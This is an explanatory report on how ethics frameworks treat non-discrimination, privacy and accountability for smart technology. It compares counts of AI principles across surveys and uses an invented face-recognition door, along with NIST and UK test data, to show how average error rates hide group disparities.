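# Non-discrimination, privacy and accountability in ethics frameworks for smart technology

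## What is smart technology, and what does an ethics framework for it contain?

Smart technology is a loose term for systems that collect data through connected devices or records and use software to infer, decide or act based on that data. Examples include electricity meters that send readings to the supplier, networks of street cameras, and programs that score loan applicants from their bank records. These systems hold a lot of information about people, and some determine what a person receives, such as a loan. Researchers, public bodies and professional associations have therefore published ethics frameworks, which list what a system's makers and operators should respect or what harm they should avoid.

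*Strangers in the Room* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2020), a study of smart devices in British homes, lists non-discrimination, privacy and accountability as typical entries in ethics frameworks. Non-discrimination requires that nobody treats people worse, or leaves them worse off, because they belong to a protected group, such as one defined by sex or ethnic origin. Privacy is protection against improper collection, inference, use and disclosure of information about people. Accountability means that a named party must explain and justify its conduct to someone who can impose consequences.

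### What counts as smart

Engineers tend to define a smart device by a combination of parts. According to *Smart Devices*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, a device needs sensors, a processor and a network connection together to set it apart from ordinary electronics.

The smart meter is probably the most ordinary example. It measures gas or electricity use and communicates in both directions. Customers and suppliers can follow consumption in real time, as POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, explains, and the supplier can remotely update the tariff or switch the payment mode. Great Britain had over 42 million smart and advanced meters at the end of June 2026, 72% of all its meters, according to *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, 2026). (Advanced meters are a type that some businesses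 have instead.) About 3.1 million of the smart meters were running in "traditional mode", without remote communication with the supplier. A meter in that state still measures energy use, but it is hard to see what makes it smart. One of Seymour and colleagues' interviewees took the same view of devices in general, saying that if you take away the internet connection, "that's the smartness gone".

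Connection is only part of what makes technology smart, because software can infer more from data than a sensor directly measures. A smart meter records the total energy that a home uses. Imperial College London's *Privacy improvements could enable smart meters to unlock lower energy bills* reports researchers' warning that machine learning, meaning software that picks up patterns from examples, could detect and estimate consumption in finer detail. Fei Teng, one of the researchers, thinks meter data should be considered no less sensitive than location, financial or health data. This strong claim makes sense only if one considers what somebody could work out from the readings.

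Owners of these devices use the word "smart" more freely than engineers do. Seymour and colleagues surveyed 120 people in the UK who owned a smart light bulb, speaker, security camera, television, kitchen appliance or thermostat, twenty for each type. They identified eight features that people associated with smart devices. Four were that the device runs apps, obeys spoken commands, connects to the internet and can be controlled remotely. The other four were closer to what worries ethicists: the device senses what is going on, responds to it, learns from past use and carries out tasks on its owner's behalf. A bulb that somebody switches on from a phone is smart by the owners' standard, though it infers almost nothing. In the 15 interviews that followed the survey, people were more uneasy about devices that could infer more. One man accepted a camera that could tell that a person was there,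 but said it "would be a bit freaky" if it could tell who the person was.

*Toward an Ethical Framework for Smart Cities and the Internet of Things*, by Singh and Murukannaiah, defines a smart city as one that digitises its infrastructure and services to improve residents' well-being, cut costs or withstand disruption. (The Internet of Things is the network of physical objects that carry sensors and connections.) Early projects dealt with street lighting, traffic congestion and air pollution, where sensors mostly measure things rather than people. Singh and Murukannaiah are more interested in what happens when data from different services are combined. Their running example is a city with trams and a public park that has cameras and gates. The tram operator knows when a passenger boards and gets off, and the park authority knows when a visitor enters and leaves. Each record shows little alone,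 but the government could combine them to reconstruct a resident's whole day and guess whom the resident met.

Smart technology need not involve a device. SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, studied "smart information systems", which it defined as the combination of artificial intelligence and big data analytics, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The project's *Report on Ethical Tensions and Social Impacts* (Ryan, Brey and colleagues, 2019) describes data sources that include sensors in houses and cars, but also company sales records, emails, social media and gene sequences. An insurer's pricing software is therefore a smart information system, though it is not a smart device. A basic smart meter is a smart device but falls outside SHERPA's definition, because it senses and transmits data without artificial intelligence. The broad definition at the start covers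 both, which matters because the same ethics frameworks are applied to both.

"Smart" is also a marketing term that implies approval. Singh and Murukannaiah found an American government publication that applied it to buildings, grids, waste management and, somewhat to their puzzlement, citizens. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that attention to the promises of smartness crowds out the question of who might be harmed. That seems right as a warning about the word, but it does not settle whether any particular meter or camera does harm, which has to be discussed in more neutral terms.

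### Six terms that frameworks run together

Writers on ethics and technology use "value", "principle", "right", "risk", "harm" and "requirement" almost interchangeably. They do different jobs, and a smart meter is enough to tell them apart:

- A value is something that people hold to be worth having or protecting, such as a private life at home.
- A principle is a general demand on conduct that follows from a value: energy suppliers should respect the privacy of households.
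- A right is a claim that a person holds against others, who then have a duty to honour it, as when a customer can insist on seeing the data that the supplier keeps.
- A risk is the possibility of damage, more or less likely and more or less serious. A burglar might get hold of the readings and learn when the house stands empty.
- A harm is the damage itself, here the burglary, though accounts of what else counts as harm differ a good deal.
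- A design requirement is a statement about a system that a test can show to be met or not met: the meter sends the supplier no more than one reading a day unless the customer has agreed to more.

A risk can exist for a long time without causing harm, or it can lead to harm within an afternoon. Berman and Cerf's *Social and Ethical Behavior in the Internet of Things* begins with the October 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's directory service. Attackers had infected millions of connected devices with malware and used them together to attack the company. The devices' owners had been living with a risk, most of them presumably without knowing it, and the harm fell on somebody else.

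The step from a principle to a design requirement causes the most trouble. *Designing the Health-Related Internet of Things* (Mittelstadt, 2017), a framework for connected health devices such as heart-rate monitors and fall detectors, addresses this on several levels. The top level contains abstract values and principles from medical ethics and data protection law, such as privacy and autonomy. The next contains nine principles for health devices, such as collecting the minimal data required. The lowest contains nine guidelines for developers, such as protecting users' privacy by default. Even the guidelines are not strictly design requirements, because no test could show that a default protects privacy "enough". Somebody still has to decide which readings leave the device, who receives them and after how many days the server deletes them.

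The label a framework gives an item is not a reliable guide to the item's level. Socitm's *Ethical framework for smart information systems* lists privacy as a requirement, but ties it to the human right to a private life, while acknowledging that the definition of privacy is controversial. By the definitions above, that entry is a principle based on a right.

### Lists of principles and lists of harms

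Most frameworks are published lists of either principles or harms. A principle framework lists the values that a system or its makers should respect. A harm framework lists the kinds of damage that a system may do, and people use it to look for that damage and record what they find.

Mittelstadt's framework is a good example of a principle framework because its parts are easy to see. Its scope is the data that health devices produce, more than the devices themselves, and its audience is developers. Its declared sources are a well-known set of principles from medical ethics, the privacy framework of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the values in data protection law. Its nine principles include respect for individual privacy, respect for the privacy of groups, and inclusiveness and diversity in design, which is close to what other lists call non-discrimination. The last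 principle is that the handling of data should be transparent and accountable. Mittelstadt also applies the guidelines to two groups of users, elderly people and children.

A list like this does not tell a developer what to do when two entries conflict, and Mittelstadt offers the nine only as a starting point for balancing interests. For example, a device that calls for help when its wearer falls makes the wearer safer, but it may also bring strangers to the door of someone who would rather have been left alone. A sensitive setting will also produce false alarms that distress the wearer and waste emergency staff's time. Berman and Cerf see a similar conflict in the proposal to let people opt out of connected systems or delete their information from them. Each person who leaves gains some privacy but makes the data less useful to everyone else, just as an online map is less useful if places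 come and go.

Harm frameworks list possible harms rather than rules of conduct. Examples include losing a job or a home, or getting a service that works badly for people like oneself. The user checks a system against the list, as a safety inspector would, to see whether it could cause any of these harms to anyone.

A case from Singh and Murukannaiah suggests that a list of principles and a list of harms can lead to different judgments, even though every principle could be rewritten as a harm to avoid. In their imagined city, the transport agency publishes how full each tram is and how many passengers are in first class. A café near the stop uses the figures to prepare for the richer customers, who buy the expensive drinks, and everyone else waits longer in a crowded shop. The café does not know any passenger's name, so a reviewer applying a principle of individual privacy would probably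 approve its use of the figures, but one looking for people left worse off would notice the customers who wait longer.

A principle can also be broken without clear harm to anyone. Suppose an energy supplier keeps ten years of half-hourly readings for no purpose, and never loses or misuses any of them. This plainly breaks the principle of collecting the minimal data required, but it is hard to say who has been hurt, unless one counts the exposure itself as a harm, as some people do.

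Frameworks do not always keep to one type of entry. Singh and Murukannaiah build theirs from a psychological theory of morality whose elements pair a virtue with a vice, such as care and harm, fairness and cheating, or liberty and oppression, so each element gives both a principle and a harm. Ryan and colleagues list 24 ethical "issues", which the SHERPA project meant as groundwork for its later guidelines. The list includes a harm (discrimination), a value (trust), a family of rights (human rights) and a risk (the potential for criminal or military use). It is useful as a survey of what people worry about, but readers who want to judge a particular system with it must work out which entries are goals and which are kinds of damage.

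Few frameworks specify who will act when somebody ignores their principles. Berman and Cerf thought this was a large part of the task. They asked who is accountable, how, and to whom when a smart system fails or is hacked. They wanted a legal framework that would also determine who could enforce compliance and on what grounds.

### A door that recognises faces

These questions become practical in rented housing, because the person who chooses the technology does not have to live with it. Seymour and colleagues asked interviewees to imagine a rented home where a landlord or another tenant had installed the smart devices. Some worried that remote control would tempt landlords to interfere in tenants' lives.

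The rest of this report uses an invented example, with invented numbers, as its common test case. A block of flats has 1,000 residents and a front door that opens by face recognition. A camera photographs the person outside, software compares the face with stored pictures of the residents, and the door opens if the match is close enough. Each resident enters four times a day.

The software does not work equally well for everybody. The residents fall into two groups, A and B, which differ in a characteristic that discrimination law protects, such as ethnic origin. The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate attempts that a recognition system refuses. At a rate of 1%, the door stays shut on average once in every hundred times a resident tries to enter.

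| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 800 | 200 |
| Entries per resident per day | 4 | 4 |
| False rejection rate | 1% | 4% |

The system logs every entry with the resident's name and the time. A vendor supplies the software and the landlord runs it, but neither has named anyone to hear complaints.

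## Which principles do the frameworks list, and how far do they agree?

There are hundreds of ethics frameworks, and most include some version of non-discrimination, privacy and accountability, though often under other names. Non-discrimination usually appears under "fairness" or "justice", and many frameworks merge accountability with "responsibility". Three research teams have counted how often each principle appears. Their figures differ a good deal, partly because the teams read different documents and partly because they sorted them differently.

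### Where the lists come from

The lists have two main ancestors, both from the 1970s. One concerned records about people and the other concerned research on people.

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of "fair information practices" for computerised records, with five rules. Nobody should run a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it. They should be able to stop an organisation from using the information for another purpose without their consent, and to correct mistakes. Finally, the organisation must make sure its data are reliable enough for their intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

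The OECD extended this approach in its 1980 privacy guidelines, which contain eight principles. They include limits on collecting and using data, security, and a person's right to see and challenge data about them. The eighth principle, accountability, makes whoever controls the data answerable for complying with the other seven. Accountability therefore entered these lists to support privacy, and only later became a requirement for technology in general. The guidelines address non-discrimination outside the eight principles, where they advise governments to ensure that nobody discriminates unfairly against the people whose data an organisation holds.

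The research tradition put more emphasis on who is harmed. A US national commission published the Belmont Report in 1979, after the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Its three principles are respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers do not pick subjects because they are poor or easy to control. This is probably the closest principle to non-discrimination in either tradition. That year the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress also published a medical ethics textbook built on four principles: autonomy, non-maleficence (not doing harm), beneficence and justice. Mittelstadt later drew on these four for his framework for health devices.

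Lists written for intelligent machines came later. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, a paper on South Korea's national list, begins its history with 13 principles of robot ethics that the European Robotics Research Network announced in 2004. Many more lists followed in the second half of the 2010s. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) collected 200 documents on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), of which 129 dated from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018.

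Growth in funding for AI research is one possible explanation for this, and Corrêa and colleagues suggest scandals as another. In 2016 journalists reported on COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to get a high-risk label and then not reoffend. In 2018 it emerged that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. The most common principle also changed, from accountability in documents from 2017 to transparency in those from 2018.

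The new lists drew on both traditions. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six earlier sets of AI principles and concluded that the four principles of medical ethics covered most of their content. They added a fifth, explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. Their scheme places privacy under non-maleficence and accountability under explicability, so a researcher who counted only headings would miss both.

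### Three counts

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined whether AI guidelines around the world were converging. No central database existed, so they began with four web pages that linked to such documents, then searched Google for phrases such as "AI principles" and followed the references in each document. By 23 April 2019 they had found 84 documents, in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Companies had issued 19 of them, government agencies 18, and universities, professional associations and other bodies the rest.

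One researcher then read the documents and tagged every relevant passage. About a third of the 3,457 tags concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted these into eleven groups. A document counts towards a principle if it contains at least one tag from that group. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency came closest, with 73, followed by justice and fairness with 68, non-maleficence and responsibility with 60 each, and privacy with 47.

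In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) identified 47 principles in a smaller set of 36 prominent documents and grouped them into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, and privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%.

Corrêa and colleagues objected to this kind of selection, arguing that anyone who wants to describe what organisations around the world think should not filter documents by popularity. They combined two public collections, of 167 and 90 documents, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. They ended with 200 documents from 37 countries, written in or translated into one of five languages. The team divided up the reading and worked from a starting list of principles. One person then reviewed the whole set, and the team merged similar principles until 17 were left. They also published their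 data, which they say the earlier teams had not done, so other people can check their decisions.

| | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 84 | 36 | 200 |
| Principles or themes | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| Fairness, justice, non-discrimination | 81% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 68.5% |
| Accountability, responsibility | 71% | 97% | 67% |

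### Why privacy scores 56% in one count and 97% in another

Part of the gap comes from the choice of documents. Jobin and colleagues accepted anything that took an ethical position on AI, whether or not it was meant as a complete list. Their 84 documents include a German report on automated driving, a paper on AI and gender inclusion, and the Toronto Declaration, which deals with equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. Someone writing about gender inclusion has less reason to mention privacy than someone drafting a general code. Fjeld and colleagues chose well-known documents, and an organisation that publishes a prominent general code usually tries to cover everything people expect to find in one.

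A smaller count supports this explanation. The philosopher Thilo Hagendorff also selected for prominence, comparing 22 guidelines that he picked for their importance in international debate. According to the summary in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), accountability, fairness and privacy appeared in about 80% of them, which is well above Jobin and colleagues' figure for privacy.

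The rest of the gap comes from how the two studies grouped their tags. Jobin and colleagues put only two kinds of tag in the privacy group, "privacy" and personal or private information. They put consent under freedom and autonomy, and security under non-maleficence. Their justice group held about sixteen kinds of tag, including equality, bias, accessibility, remedy, redress and the ability to challenge a decision. Corrêa and colleagues' privacy group includes informed consent, anonymity and data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than the stated purpose needs.

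Suppose the landlord of the block of flats publishes a short policy saying that the door will recognise only residents who have consented, that the landlord will secure the system against intruders, and that anyone refused entry can challenge the decision. Under a strict reading of Jobin and colleagues' scheme, consent counts as autonomy, protection against intruders as non-maleficence, and the challenge as justice, so the policy covers neither privacy nor responsibility. Fjeld and colleagues put consent under privacy and the ability to appeal under accountability, so in their scheme the policy covers both.

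The choice of documents probably accounts for more of the gap between Jobin and colleagues and Fjeld and colleagues than the definition of privacy does. Corrêa and colleagues used a fairly broad definition and a broad collection of documents, and found privacy in 68.5% of them. That is 12.5 points above Jobin and colleagues, who also collected documents broadly but defined privacy narrowly, and 28.5 points below Fjeld and colleagues, who selected their documents. This is a rough guess, since the teams also worked at different times and made many small decisions whose effects nobody can now separate.

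The same reasoning explains why fairness scores lower in Corrêa and colleagues' count than in Jobin and colleagues', although privacy scores higher. Corrêa and colleagues put diversity, inclusion and accessibility in a separate group, whereas Jobin and colleagues would have counted a document that mentioned only inclusion towards justice.

### What the consensus amounts to

A score of 97% for privacy means that 35 of 36 well-known documents contain at least one passage that the researchers classified under privacy. This shows real agreement about which topics belong in a code of ethics, but it is weak evidence that the writers want the same thing, as critics of the lists emphasize. Jobin and colleagues themselves found that the documents they reviewed differed over how to interpret the principles, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice.

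Few of the 84 documents defined accountability, for example. Some held developers responsible, while others named designers, institutions or the industry as a whole. They also disagreed on whether only humans could be accountable or whether an AI system could be too, in much the same way as a person. This matters for the door because the vendor and the landlord could both support accountability in principle while each expected the other to deal with complaints.

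The documents are also not independent of one another. Floridi and colleagues built their framework from six earlier lists, and the G20 group of large economies drew its 2019 principles from the OECD's. Jobin and colleagues found 17 of their documents by following references in others, which is a sensible way to search but favours documents that cite each other. If thirty organisations adopt the same few sentences, a count will show thirty endorsements. Each adoption is a kind of commitment, but perhaps only one group thought hard about the wording.

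The documents also came from only part of the world. The United States and the United Kingdom issued more than a third of those that Jobin and colleagues collected, and no African or South American country appeared separately from international organisations. Corrêa and colleagues tried to correct this, but 66% of their larger collection still came from Europe and North America, and only one document came from Africa. They think this was partly because they searched for guidelines in only five languages. Seventeen of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy, which a search for guidelines about AI would not find. The counts therefore don't show whether the missing countries share these principles.

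Emphasis also varies by type of organisation. In Corrêa and colleagues' collection, the most common principle was transparency among governments (89.5%), reliability among companies (87.5%) and fairness among civil society groups (88.2%). Jobin and colleagues found that companies wrote significantly less about discrimination than about fairness and bias. "Bias" can describe a statistical error in a program, whereas "discrimination" usually means that someone has wronged a person, often illegally. A count that merges the two terms cannot show which one companies preferred.

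Only three of the 84 documents specifically addressed developers or designers. That count somewhat understates how many were meant for engineers, because 27 addressed several groups and another 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff, who at a software company would include developers. Thirteen did not specify an audience.

Corrêa and colleagues checked whether the documents contained tools for putting principles into practice, such as self-assessment questionnaires or methods for reducing bias in software. Only 2% (about four documents) did, whereas 96% contained norms or recommendations. Nearly all (98%) contained non-binding guidance and 4.5% proposed binding rules, with a few doing both. The collection is too old for these figures to describe today's frameworks. Governments have since passed laws on AI, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* identifies fairness,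 transparency, accountability and privacy as the four principles that carried over into legislation.

A better count would record more than whether a principle is present. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI (2025)*, a comparison of governance frameworks, includes a form on which the reader notes how often each principle comes up and scores the depth of its treatment from one to five. The reader also records whether the document defines its principles clearly and provides concrete mechanisms. This would distinguish a passing reference to privacy from a ten-page chapter on it. The depth score depends on judgment, so two readers could reasonably disagree about it.

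### What the current lists contain

Three international lists of principles are especially influential. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in May 2024, and 47 jurisdictions had endorsed them by then, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements, in April 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which sets out ten principles, in November 2021.

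All three are about AI, so they do not cover a basic smart meter. Lists for cities and connected devices fill some of that gap. Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights in 2018, and its members sign a declaration of five principles. Mittelstadt's nine principles for connected health monitors are a useful comparison because he wrote them for developers.

| List | Non-discrimination | Privacy | Accountability |
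|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (2019, updated 2024) | One of several values under a principle on human rights and democracy, along with equality and fairness | Another value under the same principle, paired with data protection | A separate principle: those who build or run AI answer for its proper functioning, according to their role |
| UNESCO (2021) | "Fairness and non-discrimination", with effective remedies for people who suffer discrimination | "Right to privacy, and data protection", with privacy impact assessments | "Responsibility and accountability", with audits and protection for whistleblowers |
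| EU expert group (2019) | "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", covering unfair bias, accessibility and the involvement of affected people | "Privacy and data governance", covering also the quality of data and access to them | "Accountability", covering audits, reports of negative effects, trade-offs and redress |
| Cities Coalition (2018) | Shares an entry with transparency and accountability | Grouped with data protection and security, and covers physical places as well as online ones | In the shared entry: people can question and change unfair systems |
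| Mittelstadt (2017) | Inclusiveness and diversity in design | Separate principles for individuals and for groups, plus minimal data collection | Transparent and accountable handling of data |

All five lists address each subject, but they differ in how prominent they make it. The OECD's text on AI is the least detailed on privacy and non-discrimination, naming them only as values that those who build or run AI should respect. Until 2024, the title of the relevant principle mentioned fairness but not privacy. It now ends with the words "including fairness and privacy", as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Privacy was already in the text below the title, so a comparison of titles alone would wrongly record a new principle in 2024.

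The update changed accountability more. Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, compared the two versions and found that the OECD had moved some provisions as well as adding and amending others. Traceability, which means keeping a record of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, used to belong with robustness and safety, as did risk management. The OECD's current *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* puts both under accountability. That makes the principle more useful, because if the landlord had to explain why the door had refused a resident on a particular evening, he would need a record of what the software had decided and which version was running.

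The EU expert group's list defines the three principles most broadly. Its non-discrimination requirement extends to accessibility for people with disabilities, and its accountability requirement includes compensation or some other remedy for people whom a system has harmed. Jobin and colleagues would have classed that remedy under justice. UNESCO's text differs in that its principle on proportionality rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Under the same text, ethical responsibility and liability always lie with the people or organisations involved, not with the AI system.

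The cities' declaration suits smart technology better in one respect, because it covers privacy in physical places. People can avoid a website more easily than a street with cameras on it. However, its third principle combines transparency, accountability and non-discrimination. It gives everyone the ability to question and change unfair, biased or discriminatory systems, but does not identify who has to respond.

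More recently, in May 2025, the member states of UN-Habitat, the United Nations programme for towns and cities, adopted international guidelines on people-centred smart cities. The guidelines are non-binding and are meant to help national and local governments write their own smart-city regulations, plans and strategies, with respect for human rights as one of the aims. A landlord would therefore probably encounter them only through any rules his city or country made.

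None of the lists in the table contains a number. They all support a complaint from residents in group B that the door refuses them more often than their neighbours, but a vendor could not tell from them whether halving group B's refusal rate from 4% to 2% would be enough, or whether the gap matters if a caretaker lets people in immediately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes more generally that the OECD principles and the other sources it reviews do not include a chosen criterion for fairness.

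### Counting what people do with the principles

*Measuring What Matters (2025)* examined 791 measures for evaluating AI systems and sorted them under the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had found. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures and privacy for 14.2%. Responsibility and six other principles together accounted for about 10%. So few of the measures cover accountability, although it appears in roughly seven out of ten documents in the large counts.

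Part of the reason may be that some principles are easier to measure than others. Given enough test photographs, a tester can compute a false rejection rate for each group of residents in an afternoon. Measuring whether a landlord is accountable for his door is less straightforward, though one could count how many complaints got a reply. The large share for fairness therefore doesn't prove that researchers care about it three times as much as privacy, since it may just give them more to compute.

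*Ethics by Configuration (2026)* covers 40,079 text files in which programmers give standing instructions to coding agents, AI programs that write and change software. The files came from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 39.4% of the files contained statements related to ethics. The most common subjects were accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. This ranking, with accountability near the top, differs from that of the measures.

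The researchers also read 702 excerpts closely to see what the instructions meant in practice. Accountability mostly meant that the agent had to wait for a human to approve its next step, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The rules mainly concerned the people developing the software, not its users or society. Fairness was mainly about accessibility and adapting software to other languages and regions, and none of the excerpts was about discrimination.

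## What does non-discrimination ask for, and which harms does it target?

Non-discrimination forbids both direct and indirect discrimination, although most frameworks do not separate them. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, is treating somebody worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, happens when a rule that is the same for everyone leaves one group worse off without a good enough reason.

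A landlord who programmed the door to ignore members of group B after ten at night would be discriminating directly. The software in the example applies the same test to every face, and the landlord may not know which group a resident belongs to, but members of B are still locked out more often. In British and EU law, the landlord could defend this by showing that the door serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Keeping strangers out is a legitimate aim, but proportionality is harder to show, because an electronic key would also keep most strangers out and would work equally well for both groups.

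Governments disagree about how much attention indirect discrimination deserves. In April 2025 President Trump told US federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, arguing that the doctrine pushes employers and others to balance groups by race.

Software sometimes discriminates directly. European insurers, for example, used sex to set premiums until the EU's highest court banned the practice from December 2012. But few designers today would write a protected characteristic into a rule, so discrimination by data-driven systems is usually indirect.

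### How a system discriminates without a rule about groups

A system can discriminate through proxies, which are data that stand in for a characteristic the system is not given. A lender can delete ethnic origin from its records, but if the members of an ethnic group live mostly in a few postcodes, a program that marks down those postcodes will also mark down the group.

Another source of discrimination is unrepresentative data. Face-recognition software learns from large collections of photographs, which developers often gathered from the web without much thought about who was in them. One influential collection, built from news photographs, was 77.5% men, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* by the Federation of American Scientists, an American science policy organisation. The paper also describes a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did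 better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. Equal numbers do not fully solve the problem. A later collection had as many Asian and Indian faces as white and African ones, but the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame, so the viewing conditions still differed by group.

A system can also make more errors for one group because of where or how it is installed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition algorithms, gives two examples in *FRTE Demographics*. Poor lighting can leave dark-skinned people under-exposed, and a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people photographs them at a bad angle. Both make the software more likely to miss a genuine match. False matches, where the software mistakes two people for one, vary between groups even when the pictures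 are good. NIST names too few training pictures of a group as a possible cause.

If the door were real, it would make sense to check the lamp above it before blaming the vendor. The result would also affect who should pay for the repair, since the landlord chose the entrance and the vendor chose the training data.

### Three kinds of harm

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, a study of software that generates images, use a classification of harms by Renee Shelby and colleagues. Three of its categories describe what discrimination does to a group. (The others concern relations between individuals and effects on society as a whole.)

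- Allocative harm is the loss of a good or an opportunity, such as a job, a loan or entry to one's home.
- Quality-of-service harm means that a system works less well for some groups than for others. Kiden and colleagues point out that it can create extra work for the people concerned, who have to find ways of making the system work for them.
- Representational harm means that a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group.

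The same refusal at the door could cause all three kinds of harm. Having to take off a hat, step back and try again is a quality-of-service harm, and it falls mostly on individual members of B. If the second and third attempts also fail and nobody is there to help, the resident loses the use of their home for the evening, which is an allocative harm. If the screen shows "unknown person" in front of the neighbours, the system marks members of B as outsiders more often than members of A, which is arguably a representational harm.

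How much harm a refusal does depends mostly on whether the person has another way to get in. Patrick Grother, who works on the tests at NIST, said that a failure to match in a one-to-one search "might be merely an inconvenience", as when a phone unlocks on the second attempt. That is fair for a phone, which also takes a passcode, but a refusal is more serious at a front door with no keyhole. A landlord could avoid this allocative harm by letting tenants use keys as well, without changing the algorithm.

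False matches can do far more damage. In 2020 American police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he had not committed, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail. By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, mostly of Black people.

Attempts to correct one harm can produce another. Google's Gemini once generated racially diverse pictures of Nazi soldiers, which Kiden and colleagues attribute to an effort to enforce diversity regardless of what the user asked for. They argue that researchers should name the specific harm they are addressing, because a general label such as "algorithmic bias" can obscure who suffers and how. A fix aimed at bias in general may therefore miss the people it was meant to help.

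### What an average hides

The 800 members of group A try the door 3,200 times a day, and it wrongly rejects 1% of those attempts, or 32. The 200 members of group B try it 800 times a day, and it wrongly rejects 4% of those attempts, which is also 32.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Wrongful refusals per day | 32 | 32 | 64 |
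| False rejection rate | 1% | 4% | 1.6% |
| One resident's refusals | once in 25 days | about once in 6 days | about once in 16 days |

Over a year the door refuses a member of A about 15 times and a member of B about 58 times. A vendor could still truthfully advertise a false rejection rate of 1.6%, which would give a landlord no reason to suspect a problem. Counting the refusals in each group would not reveal the difference either, since the totals are equal. One has to divide each total by the number of people in the group.

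The overall rate is also a poor guide to improvement. Halving A's rate to 0.5% would bring the overall rate down to 1.2%, and so would halving B's rate to 2%. A vendor paid to reduce the overall rate therefore has no reason to choose the repair that helps B, and will probably choose the one that helps A if A's pictures are easier to work with. The overall rate also falls as the minority shrinks. If only 50 of the 1,000 residents belonged to B, it would be 1.15% at the original rates, although each of those 50 would be locked out as often as before.

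The gap is three percentage points in absolute terms and a factor of four in relative terms. If a new version cuts both rates to a quarter, to 0.25% and 1%, the factor is still four, but the absolute difference falls to 0.75 points, and members of B now face the error rate that members of A faced before. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the relative gap may stop mattering when errors become very rare. It also warns that it is too early to dismiss the relative gap, because a large one under good conditions may predict a large absolute gap under bad ones. This caution seems right for a door, which has to work in the rain as well as in good conditions.

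### Measured error rates

NIST runs a large, continuing test of face recognition algorithms submitted by developers. It uses photographs that are not public, so nobody can tune an algorithm to them. It measures false matches by comparing high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The cutoff, the similarity score above which the software declares a match, gives about three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. NIST measures missed matches by comparing portraits with medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks.

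According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the March 2025 results, groups differed fairly little in missed matches and much more in false matches. For the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The best algorithm had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

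Such extreme ratios need careful interpretation because small groups give noisy estimates, and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds more noise. Wrong names on some visa photographs may also have been counted as false matches, and such errors may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told the federation that in practice the firm sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. He may be right about his own customers, but a private remark from a seller is weaker evidence than a test on over a billion pairs of images.

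Newer results also show demographic gaps. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, Grother (2026) showed that one algorithm's false match rate for men aged 20 to 35 ranged from one in 24,000 to one in 1,550 depending on region of birth. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps persisted in NIST's latest results even though the leading algorithms had changed.

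A UK test shows more clearly how the choice of cutoff matters. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the algorithm that British police used to search their national database of custody photographs. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, to search a gallery of about 180,000 images, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. The volunteer had a picture in the gallery in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

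| | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cutoff (0.9): right person missed | 2.1% | 13.1% | 8.7% |
| Strict cutoff (0.9): false match returned | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Looser cutoff (0.8): right person missed | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Looser cutoff (0.8): false match returned | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |

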